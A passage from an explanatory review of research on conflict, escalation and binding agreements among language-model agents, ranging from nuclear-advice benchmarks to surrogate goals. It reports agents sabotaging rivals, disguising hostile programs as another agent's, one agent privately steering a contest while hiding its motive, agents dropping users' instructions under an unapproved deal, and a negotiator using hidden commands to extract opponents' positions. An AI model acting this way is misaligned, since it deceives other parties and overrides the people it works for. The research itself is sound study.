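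Models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that the difference may not be bias, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

These rates look much lower than those in Payne's games, 95% of which reached the level of a limited nuclear strike, partly because a game gives each player many chances to escalate. A player that makes a certain choice on 5% of turns will make it at least once in 64% of 20-turn games. The benchmark also has no opponent that replies, so a model can't end up in a spiral of escalation.

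A third set of experiments, in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), made a nuclear attack as tempting as possible. Nine models advised a country on the last move of a game after nine scripted rounds of rising pressure. A launch would guarantee victory, and the other side had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. The models were told that the leadership expected to win, and the prompt contained nothing about civilians or ethics.

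The three experiments all used GPT-5.2, and got very different results:

- In the benchmark, it chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers.
- In Payne's games, it reached the level of a limited nuclear strike whenever it faced a deadline, but never deliberately chose full nuclear war.
- In Touchent's experiment, it launched every time when the prompt was in English, even when its side was already winning easily.

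The language of the prompt also affected some models. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. With an English prompt, adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese left it at 37%. A model's escalation rate in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how it would treat a fault on a shared server. Patterns that appear in several settings, such as models interpreting accidents or interference as hostility, are more reliable.

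### A turf war between three copies

Anthropic found the same misreading in its turf-war experiment, where three copies of a Claude model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. Each copy had its own computer and four hours to get its version running on a fourth computer. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model tested.

All the models tested mistook the interference for sabotage, and real sabotage followed, which gave them grounds for suspicion. Some copies disguised a hostile program as another agent's. With three agents, this could lead the victim to retaliate against the wrong one.

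Some copies also left programs running that kept shutting down rivals' work. These programs are the closest thing in the experiments to an automated commitment, but the agents wrote them during a conflict; Anthropic didn't give them to some agents and withhold them from others. The agents that wrote them were probably already more aggressive, so comparing episodes with and without the programs wouldn't show how much the programs themselves added to the conflict.

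Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- **Force:** one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to stop, or agreed on some other way to settle the matter.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going on after four hours.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens of episodes unsettled, while Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled theirs within two hours. Truces usually began when an agent realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. The agents then explained themselves in notes or messages attached to their code, and some apologised. They removed their hostile programs and asked a human to decide. Removing the programs was essential because they would otherwise have kept attacking after the truce.

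In some of the 98% of Mythos 5 episodes that ended in a truce, one agent first won by force, then gave the others back their access and negotiated. When Mythos Preview, an earlier model, considered taking away the others' access, it noted that this could harm "real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable. An agent may therefore see force as a way to end a conflict, and a more capable agent can use it faster. Anthropic concludes that greater capability doesn't by itself make models better at resolving such disputes.

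The programming agents often made peace, whereas no model ever conceded anything in Payne's crises. This may be partly because the models differed, as Mythos 5 is much newer than Claude Sonnet 4, but the situations differed too. The programming agents could write to each other freely, call in a human and undo most of the damage, and they all had some interest in a program that worked. Payne's players had none of these advantages. Testing the same model in both situations would help show how much the situation matters.

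Anthropic's results don't settle how models released after Mythos 5 behave, and developers' own reports may not help much either. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson looked at system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. The only multi-agent tests in them were some basic tests of ability for Claude Opus 5 and a business simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. Anderson also expects that as developers train models more intensively to complete tasks, small mistakes in the models' instructions could lead to more conflicts of this kind. The turf-war experiment didn't test this prediction, because it didn't vary how the models were trained.

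### Settling it with a contest

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents instead agreed to compare how well the program performed in each programming language and keep the version that did best. The agent working in Rust proposed a measurable standard that sounded neutral, but noted privately that Rust would probably win. It also reminded itself not to look as if it was choosing the standard for that reason. Rust won, and the other two agents gave up control of the program.

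Anthropic calls this a commitment device that the agents negotiated themselves. It was closer to a promise, because nothing prevented the losers from going back on their word. They apparently lost nothing but the contest by keeping it, and the agreement worked because all three agents did. Two of the same agents might not have kept their word with a rival that accepted the contest and then ignored the result.

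The contest also had a drawback for the users, because two of the three agents abandoned their users' instructions under an agreement that no user had approved. At most one user could have got the language they wanted, so two would have been disappointed anyway. But a human might have preferred a slower program in a language the staff could maintain, and the contest didn't measure maintainability. The agents that stopped and asked for a decision left the choice to someone entitled to make it.

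### Finding out what really happened

Agents could avoid some conflicts if they were better at working out what caused an incident, and other experiments by Anthropic test parts of this skill. In one, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place about 30 times a second. In one run, the programs sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. No agent was attacking another, but the requests would look like an attack to any agent with a rule to block whoever disrupts its service.

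Anthropic found that agents built on one model often act alike in the same situation. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where they could communicate, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which left them all worse off. This supports the concern that allies running the same model may misjudge an incident in the same way.

Agents also have to judge what others tell them. In another test, an agent chose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent was not warned. It could identify the liar from contradictions between reports. As the rate of lying increased, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. An agent that trusts every report could be misled into retaliating against an innocent party.

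Sometimes only one agent knows the truth, so more suspicion doesn't always help. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts all four knew pointed to the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents pointed to the right one. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

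An accident can leave agents in the same position. Suppose four agents share the server, and all can see that the search agent was writing heavily when the disk filled up. Only one has noticed the log file that caused the problem. If it doesn't mention the file, or the others don't give its evidence enough weight, all four may agree to blame the search agent.

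## Do binding agreements help language-model agents cooperate?

Binding agreements help language-model agents cooperate, sometimes a great deal, when the agreements work as intended. In the most thorough test so far, models that nearly always defected without an agreement mostly cooperated once they could sign a contract or let a mediator choose for them. But the test included no accidents, so it can't show how such agreements fail.

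### The same games with and without agreements

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how six models behave with and without binding agreements. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points and made more than 8,500 decisions.

The models played four games in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but self-interest leads to defection:

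- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0.
- In the Public Goods game, three players each choose whether to put a point into a pot. The pot grows by half and all three share it equally, so a player gets back only half of each point it puts in.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that many points. Otherwise the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2, so each wants to name a number just below the other's.
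- In the Trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

The researchers then changed the rules in one of four ways. Under *repetition*, the same two players kept meeting, with an 80% chance of another round each time. Under *reputation*, players changed partners every round but could see a new partner's recent record. The other two changes, a mediator and a contract, let players bind themselves.

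### How a mediator and a contract change the game

A mediator makes moves for any player that delegates to it, following a rule everyone can read in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good rule is to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. If the other player chooses its own move, the mediator defects, so delegating earns the same as defecting. A player therefore never loses by delegating. If the mediator cooperated even for a lone delegator, the other player could exploit that delegator by defecting and earn 3.

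A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2 points.

| With the contract | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each player now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 point would make cooperation the better choice. The payments only move points from one player to the other, so the contract can raise the total only by changing what the players do.

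Each model wrote a proposal for a mediator or a contract, all of them voted, and only the winning proposal took effect. A contract also needed every player's signature. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four changes can sustain full cooperation among rational players, if repeated games are likely enough to continue and reputations include enough history. But it is also an equilibrium for everyone to reject the agreement and defect, so the theory doesn't predict which change will work best.

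### What the models did

Without any of the changes, the newer models defected in nearly every game. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, though it seldom did so in the Public Goods game.

The study's results tables give average points, from which the share of cooperative moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be calculated. Each cooperative move takes 1 point from the player who makes it and gives the other player 2, so the average payoff is 1 plus the share of moves that were cooperative. The other columns show how much of the possible gain from cooperation the players achieved across all four games, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates.

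| Rules | Cooperative moves, Prisoner's Dilemma | Share of possible gain, all games | Same, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged game | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 41% | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 36% | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediator | 83% | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 84% | 80% | 100% |

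Contracts had their biggest advantage in the three-player Public Goods game, where they achieved 88% of the possible gain, compared with 47% for mediators and 33% for repetition. In the Trust game, however, repetition did best, with 89% against 78% for contracts. Models had difficulty writing a good contract for that game, probably because its two players have different choices.

For the last column, the researchers simulated users gradually switching to the models that scored best. In the unchanged games, this removed the few remaining cooperators, but with repetition, mediators or contracts, cooperation became almost universal. The simulation changed how common each model was, but not how it played. Much of the improvement probably came from GPT-4o becoming rarer. It often failed to delegate to a mediator and got only 24% of the possible gain from mediation, while Claude and both versions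 of Gemini got at least 85%. Still, this is good evidence that pressure to score well can favour agents that accept binding agreements.

A binding agreement can also leave one of its signers worse off. In the Public Goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have got if everyone had cooperated. The contracts applied the same point transfers to every player, so Claude can only have lost points by choosing the action that earned fewer points when others didn't. Both averages are uncertain because the results varied widely between repeats.

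### Why changing partners hurt cooperation

Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed, even though players could see each other's records. In the reputation games, models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

These games, which had no binding agreements, show how a conflict might spread without any pledges. If A defects against B and C punishes A by defecting, that defection goes on C's record, and D may then punish C without knowing that C had a reason. Records of C's earlier partners should help D tell punishment from aggression, but models cooperated slightly less when they had such records. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative players could spoil everyone's interactions, though they did not trace how individual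 defections spread.

### What happens if the record is wrong?

The agreements in these experiments always worked exactly as written. The mediator correctly identified who had delegated, and the contract charged the right player. A model could choose its move at random, for example by cooperating with 90% probability, and later partners saw only the resulting move. This was the closest thing to an error in the experiments.

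Incompatible agreements could not arise either, because a vote selected one proposal for everyone. Tewolde and colleagues chose this design because they expected agents to struggle to settle on the same proposal if offered several similar ones at once. Agents from different companies may have no such vote. The agreements in the study also could not commit a player to act on behalf of a third party.

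The experiment has no recording errors, so it gives agents no reason to prefer a contract with smaller payments. If both players cooperate under the 2-point contract, each ends with 2 points. But if the system wrongly records A as defecting, A pays 2 points and ends with 0, while B ends with 4. A sample contract from the study's published prompts pays a player 18 points for one action and charges 3 for the other. If it rewards cooperation in the same game, both players still end with 2 points when nothing goes wrong, but the same recording error leaves A with −19 and B with 23.

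Even the larger error only transfers points, whereas retaliation usually destroys something. A mistake under a contract may therefore do less total harm than one that triggers an attack. But B gains 21 points from the error, so it has a strong reason to cause one.

### Models that write programs for each other

A published program can carry out its own rule without the outside enforcement that a contract needs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can make use of this.

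The researchers first tested whether models could understand the code. The models read 239 programs written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models were also less accurate when a program made random choices. This could be a problem for rules that forgive at random, which are among the best at ending accidental feuds.

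In the main experiment, two agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played ten rounds against each other. Each program received the other's code as input. The agents then saw the results and the code, wrote new programs, and played again, for ten sets of rounds in all. There were three kinds of agent:

- Payoff maximisers tried only to score as many points as possible.
- Cooperative agents had the same aim but had to avoid deceiving or exploiting the other side.
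- Deceptive agents could mislead the other side whenever it helped, including through the way they wrote their code.

The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gets one point for any coin it collects, but loses two points whenever the other player takes a coin of the first player's colour.

As instructed, the deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses in the other side's code more often than the other agents did, and only they regularly used feints, code written mainly to mislead its reader. One wrote a Coin Game program that simulated the other player's reply to each possible move before choosing. Yet deception brought no large advantage. The cooperative agents lost only a few points to the other two kinds, partly because they often wrote defences against the previous program they had faced.

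The programs also relied less on reading code as the game went on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and ended up resembling tit-for-tat, responding to the other side's past moves instead of analysing its program. This is easier than interpreting code, but as with tit-for-tat, one accidental defection can set off a cycle of retaliation.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated populations in which the more successful kinds of agent became more common. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could end up all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on its starting mix. The researchers call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. The simulations show which of three kinds of agent would survive, but not that no better program exists.

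As in *CoopEval*, every move took effect as the program chose. The agents wrote their programs independently, so their rules could clash, but they had nine chances to rewrite them. Two companies whose rules clash on a shared server might do serious damage before either could change them. The experiment had only two players, so it couldn't include promises to defend a third. Lin and colleagues had models improve their programs using feedback from test runs, but they studied coordination games and a shared foraging task, where agents have less reason to threaten each other.

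### Two moral rules that punish each other

Agents can also publish their rules in plain English. In a 2026 tournament by Glass, one player, the dictator, could split 60 units equally with a recipient or keep everything. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' written strategies and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Each of the nine strategies played against every strategy, including itself, in both roles.

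Conditional strategies did best. The winner, which shared only with players that would share with it, scored 59.1, compared with 48.1 for a strategy that always shared and 40.4 for one that always took everything. On this evidence, a readable commitment to reciprocate can protect an agent from exploitation even if the two sides never meet again.

The second- and third-placed strategies were also conditional, but they came into conflict with each other. Both were willing to share with cooperative players and refused to share with selfish ones. They disagreed about how to treat a player that always shares:

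- The "coalition" strategy punished it, because giving to selfish players helps them survive.
- The "chivalry" strategy defended it, by treating every player as that player would treat someone who always shares.

When the two agents met, each took everything from the other because their rules about a third party were incompatible, even though that party wasn't in the game. Neither agent had made a mistake or misread the other's text, and no accident set off the conflict. This is the clearest case in these experiments of well-meant commitments producing a conflict.

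The conflict did harm only because Glass assumes that each additional unit is worth less than the one before. If both players share, each gets 30 units in each of its two roles, and if both take, each gets 60 as dictator and nothing as recipient. Each player's total is 60 units either way, but under this assumption getting 30 units twice is worth 6.9 points, while getting 60 once is worth 4.1.

It also made little difference to total value which side won the dispute. In simulated populations under strong pressure to score well, the coalition strategy and its allies won from about 80% of starting mixes, and chivalry and its allies won from about 20%. Nearly everyone cooperated once one side had won, and total value differed by only 0.3% between the two outcomes.

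This tournament also gives a rough measure of how often models read the same commitment differently. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. A cybersecurity filter wrongly blocked eight of Fable 5's decisions, so an older model made them instead. All the disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether a strategy counted as supporting selfish players. A misreading affected only one payment in this tournament, but it could start a feud between agents that keep meeting.

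### Threats and failed deals

Language-model agents often fail to make deals that are available to them. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026), on communication between different organisations' agents, reports impasses in 42% to 70% of negotiations where a deal was possible, depending on the experimental condition. For one pair of agents, the rate reached 92%. Some other negotiations ended because they reached the limit on turns (126 of 349 in one condition), so a failed negotiation doesn't always mean that an agent refused to give way.

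*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger competition, held to study which bargaining styles lead to deals. The researchers invited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents, all built on GPT-4o mini. The agents then held about 120,000 negotiations over a used chair, a rental agreement and a job offer. According to the business school MIT Sloan, the version published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences covers more than 180,000 negotiations.

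Friendly agents reached significantly more deals than cold ones but got less from each deal. Assertive agents got more from their deals and did not reach them significantly more or less often. The agent with the best overall results prepared thoroughly, which included setting a point at which it would walk away. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, one of the highest rates in the competition, and got nothing from the rest.

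The walk-away point was the closest thing to a commitment, but it was only an instruction in a prompt, which an opponent can trick an agent into revealing. The agent that claimed the most value for itself hid commands in its messages that made opponents reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them for better terms. Its opponents rated negotiating with it among the worst experiences in the competition. An agent that relies on keeping its minimum secret can therefore lose that protection without knowing it.

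Other researchers have begun to study explicit threats. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) labels a message as threatening if it uses the prospect of harm to pressure the other side, but not if it only explains the rules. In its example, one agent says it will take all the stones, leaving both agents with nothing, unless the other leaves it one. The threat resembles those in the game of Chicken, but the message alone doesn't bind the agent to carry it out. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) scripts threats from an airline to an airport to test a safeguard.

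A direct test of the danger of incompatible demands would have to let both agents lock in their minimum terms before either sees the other's. Chlaß and Miettinen ran such a test with people, but an equal split was the obvious demand. A harder test would give language-model agents two reasonable standards of fairness that lead to different demands.

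## Which safeguards limit escalation, and what do they cost?

Safeguards can limit escalation by changing an agent's commitments or what happens around the agent before it acts. Most reduce deterrence or speed to some degree. Proposals called safe Pareto improvements would reduce the damage without weakening anyone's threats, but they require agents to verify far more about each other than most can today. The evidence comes mainly from mathematical models and financial markets, with a few early tests on language models.

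| Safeguard | What it limits | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the response | Over-retaliation | Deterrence of attacks worth more than the cap |
| Expiry date | Outdated rules | Protection near the end date |
| Standard of proof | Retaliation against innocent parties | Responses to some real attacks |
| Waiting period | Retaliation for faults that soon explain themselves | A fast response to real attacks |
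| Boomerang protocol | Incompatible demands | Commitments that bind at once |
| Safe Pareto improvement | Damage when a threat or demand fails | Little, if its conditions hold |
| Conditional disclosure | Conflict over hidden facts | Some secrecy |
| Hotlines and shared logs | Misattribution | Some secrecy, and the expense of running them |
| Human confirmation | Mistaken triggers | Speed |
| Automatic pause | Fast cascades | Legitimate activity during the pause |

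### Changing the commitment

Forgiving strategies and defence pacts that exclude allies who struck first both build restraint into the commitment. A cap also does this, by limiting the size of each response. Suppose the billing and search agents on the shared server answer each stoppage with one that lasts 20% longer, and a false alarm causes a first stoppage of one minute. Without a cap, the twentieth reply lasts 38 minutes. With a 10-minute cap, the agents reach the limit at the thirteenth reply and then keep stopping each other for 10 minutes at a time.

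Capping the total time each agent can stop the other during an incident can end the feud. If the cap is 30 minutes each, the retaliation adds up to an hour at most. But each agent has to count the other's replies as part of the same incident, or the cap will reset with every reply. The cap also limits deterrence. If 30 minutes of downtime costs the search company $300, an attack worth $500 to it is still profitable.

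An expiry date stops a rule from staying in force after the circumstances it was written for have changed. It can also limit false alarms, because the chance of one grows the longer a rule is in force. A rule with a 2% chance of firing by mistake each month has about a one in five chance of doing so at least once in a year. Renewing the rule automatically every month leaves that risk unchanged, so expiry helps only if someone reviews the rule before renewing it. But a rival may wait for the rule to lapse, or attack earlier because it expects cooperation to end. In Chupilkin's experiment, every game with a known end finished in an attack.

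A standard of proof guards against misattribution. Suppose the server has 100 stoppages a year, of which 10 are attacks by a neighbour and 90 are accidents. Using a single check of the logs, the agent would blame the neighbour for 90% of the attacks and 20% of the accidents. The table shows what happens if the agent requires one, two or three such checks to implicate the neighbour before it retaliates, assuming the checks' errors are independent.

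| Checks that must agree | Attacks punished | Accidents punished | Share of retaliation that is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 18 | 67% |
| Two | 8.1 | 3.6 | 31% |
| Three | 7.3 | 0.7 | 9% |

With one check, most retaliation is mistaken because accidents are much more common than attacks. Three checks nearly eliminate these mistakes, but the chance of punishing a real attack falls from 90% to 73%. Making each punishment 23% larger would restore the average penalty for attacking, and the total harm to innocent neighbours would still fall by about 95%. But if all three checks use the same faulty log, they may make the same mistake, and the extra checks will add little.

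A waiting period helps when the cause of an incident becomes clear with time. If routine maintenance fixes 80% of accidental stoppages within 10 minutes, an agent that uses one check but waits 10 minutes before blocking anyone avoids about 14 mistaken blocks a year. If a block ends an attack immediately, waiting adds 10 minutes to each of the nine attacks the check detects, or 90 minutes in total. The wait is worthwhile if a mistaken block does more harm than about six minutes of attack. The agent can reduce the harm from waiting by protecting itself at once, for example by moving to a backup server, and delaying only the retaliatory block.

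Waiting doesn't change the response gain, so an exchange that would have escalated still will, just more slowly. The extra time helps only if someone uses it to investigate or intervene.

### The boomerang protocol

The boomerang protocol uses a waiting period to stop agents from locking in incompatible demands before they learn of each other's. It is a proposed set of rules for a service that registers commitments, such as a blockchain or an international body. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 and get nothing if both insist on 60. With a waiting period of one minute, the protocol could work like this:

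1. Agent A publishes a demand for 60. Agent B publishes the same demand a second later, before it has seen A's. Neither demand is binding yet.
2. During the next minute, both agents see that their demands clash and that A published first.
3. Before its own minute ends, each agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its demand. The seal is a cryptographic code that hides the decision but prevents the agent from changing it later.
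4. Only B, which published second, may make its decision depend on the other's. It submits "If A keeps its demand, I withdraw mine."
5. The agents reveal their decisions after the deadline. A has kept its demand, so B withdraws. A gets 60 and B gets 40.

The seal keeps A from proving early that it will stand firm. A cancellation rule reinforces the seal. Anyone who learns a decision before the deadline may cancel the commitment, so B can cancel A's demand if A shows B its decision early.

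Under the protocol, the agents still race, but at the beginning. Publishing first is worth 20 in this example, so both agents have a reason to publish immediately and think afterwards. They could also race to submit their sealed decisions, because a quick submission suggests that an agent doesn't intend to withdraw. To address this second race, the proposal allows decisions only after part of the waiting period has passed.

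B may also refuse to yield by submitting an unconditional decision to keep its demand, hoping that A will withdraw. If A keeps its demand too, they clash. The order of publication makes a clash less likely by giving both agents the same expectation about who should yield, but it doesn't rule one out.

An optional rule lets the agents improve on a hasty first demand. B can offer a better deal and allow A to withdraw its demand on condition that B honours the deal. But A may keep rejecting offers in the hope of a better one until time runs out.

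The protocol's greatest weakness is probably that agents can make commitments outside it. An agent that has already hard-coded a demand into its own software has no reason to use a service that makes it wait. An agent could also announce its decision publicly and pay a trusted intermediary to submit it, which would make the decision credible early without revealing the sealed version. Even if everyone used the service honestly, a new commitment could not deter attacks during its first minute.

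### Keeping the threat but reducing the damage

Making a clash less harmful can backfire, because agents then risk making incompatible demands more often. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed *safe Pareto improvements* to avoid this problem. These are changes in how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off as the original bargaining would have, whatever its outcome.

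One safeguard is a *surrogate goal*. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* describes a rival that threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless a business leaves the local market. The business makes its agent care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertisements, so the rival can threaten to burn the money instead. Suppose the advertisements would cost the business $1,000, leaving the market would cost it $600, and its agent gives in to 70% of such threats.

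| | Threat to advertise | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent gives in | 70% | 70% |
| Rival's average spending | $30 | $30 |
| Business's average loss | $720 | $420 |

If the rival threatens to burn money instead of spending it on advertisements that damage the business, it is just as likely to get its way and spends the same amount on average. The business saves $300 because a refusal no longer leads to those advertisements. But the rival has no reason to prefer the new threat, so the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making it slightly cheaper. For example, the agent might take a threat to burn $99 as seriously as a threat to spend $100 on advertisements.

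The same method could reduce the damage from a false alarm. Instead of blocking the search agent, the billing agent could destroy some of its own computing credits, equal in value to what it would have lost by blocking. If the search agent cared about this as much as about being blocked, the threat would deter it equally well. If a log file triggered the rule by mistake, the billing agent would lose its credits, but the search service would keep running.

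This works only under certain conditions:

- The other side must be able to verify that the agent will respond to the substitute threat as it would to the original.
- The agent must not pursue the surrogate goal in other situations, for example by spending its owner's money to stop an artist from burning banknotes.
- The owner must not demand more because a failed threat no longer hurts.
- The owner may have to adopt the surrogate goal before making other bargaining commitments, while it still has something to lose from a high demand.

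The third condition is hard to define precisely. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines an agent that demands 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part in the arrangement. This looks acceptable, but the agent would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the counterpart wouldn't take part. The prospect of a less harmful conflict has therefore raised its demand. Researchers disagree about whether an arrangement has to rule this out.

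#### Making a crash less costly

Two sides can also agree on a safe Pareto improvement. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies *token games*. The players choose moves that do nothing by themselves, and a binding agreement turns each combination of moves into real actions and payments.

One example is a version of Chicken in which the second driver can also concede, giving the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose to concede, because swerving always gives a higher payoff, but the agreement can use this option.

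| Moves | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both drive straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First drives straight, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second drives straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the second row, the second driver concedes and the first pays it 3 of the 8. If both choose to drive straight, they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, so each gets −2 on average. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This keeps the incentives the same, so the drivers should choose to drive straight exactly as often as before, but no outcome is worse for either driver.

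Without the extra option, an agreement of this kind can't help. When the payoffs are 5 and 1, one driver can gain only if the other loses, so an agreement has to leave those payoffs as they are, whichever driver gets the 5. This fixes both 5 and 1 on each driver's scale, and changing the −9 would then alter the incentives.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by bringing in an outside investor. If both drivers choose to drive straight, both actually swerve, which gives each of them 3, and each pays the investor 12. Each therefore ends up with −9, as in a crash. The investor pays in advance for the chance to receive the 24. In the equilibrium where the drivers choose at random, each chooses straight one time in six, so both do one time in 36, and the chance is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a point. The drivers share that payment whatever happens.

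An investor in this position profits when the drivers clash, so it has a reason to provoke them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the investor can't influence the drivers' choices. For software agents, that assumption would fail if the investor could send a false report to one of the agents' data feeds.

In tests on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, agreements that allowed payments between players produced larger safe Pareto improvements than earlier methods, and produced them far more often. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use.

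#### Renegotiating after a clash

Agents can also keep their original demands and change only what happens if those demands clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this renegotiation. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AIs are choosing the values of their successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Under renegotiation, each keeps its demand but also proposes that, if the demands clash, they fight without the device. The proposals match, so they fight without it. They could instead agree to simulate the war and accept the result.

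The Center's April 2026 agenda explains why agents might turn down an arrangement that would benefit them all. An agent may fear that others, whether or not they take part themselves, will bargain harder once they know it is willing to take part. Agents may also insist on different improvements, which recreates the bargaining problem. The 2024 paper gives conditions under which every agent prefers to take part and none ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded. But the agents have to commit independently and be able to verify how the others' programs would have acted in other circumstances. One of the paper's algorithms needs revision because it makes a fallback offer even to an agent that renegotiates aggressively.

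The Center plans to test whether current models recommend hasty commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements later. Developers could make the same mistake with a rule that sounds sensible. If they barred an AI from changing its values without human approval, it couldn't adopt a surrogate goal when no human could be reached during a crisis. The Center found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even with substantial guidance.

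#### Tests on language models

*Implementing surrogate goals* tested models that are now old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 101 written scenarios. Each scenario had two versions, one with a normal threat and one in which the other side threatened to burn its own money. A model with a surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often.

Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Training GPT-3.5 on examples worked much better, and so did splitting the task into three separate prompts. The first prompt asked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, and the second rewrote that threat as a normal one. The third asked for a response to the rewritten version, so the model answering it never saw that the real threat was harmless.

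The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, while training changed them by about 9%. However, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, until the researchers told them not to.

These results show that a model can treat a substitute threat much like a real one. But the threats were scripted, so the tests don't show whether a rival would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

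### Disclosing information on conditions

Some conflicts happen because one side can't safely reveal a fact that would prevent them. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which two countries dispute a territory and the first doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. The second could admit inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences.

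Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. The second country would win 80% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak, so war is worth 60 to a strong country and 10 to a weak one. The first country thinks there is a 30% chance that its opponent is strong. If it offers 60, the opponent accepts either way and the first country keeps 40. If it offers 10, a weak opponent accepts and the first country keeps 90, but a strong opponent goes to war, which is worth nothing to the first country. Offering 10 gives the first country 63 on average, so it accepts a 30% chance of war.

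A strong opponent could avoid the war by letting inspectors verify its strength. But if the inspection would reveal its weak point and it would then lose 30 to a sneak attack, an offer of 60 would leave it with only 30. The opponent does better by refusing the inspectors and fighting.

Conditional disclosure solves this problem. The second country's program admits the inspectors only if the first country's program is committed to leaving the weak point alone and offering a strong opponent 65. The first country then keeps 35 instead of getting nothing from a war, and the second gets 65 instead of 60.

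Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any efficient outcome that gives every player at least as much as it could get if the others punished it. The proof relies on demanding assumptions: players can't fake what they disclose, they can make their commitments depend on each other's, and they start with the same beliefs about how likely each hidden fact is. If a player departs from the agreement, the others punish it without revealing their secrets.

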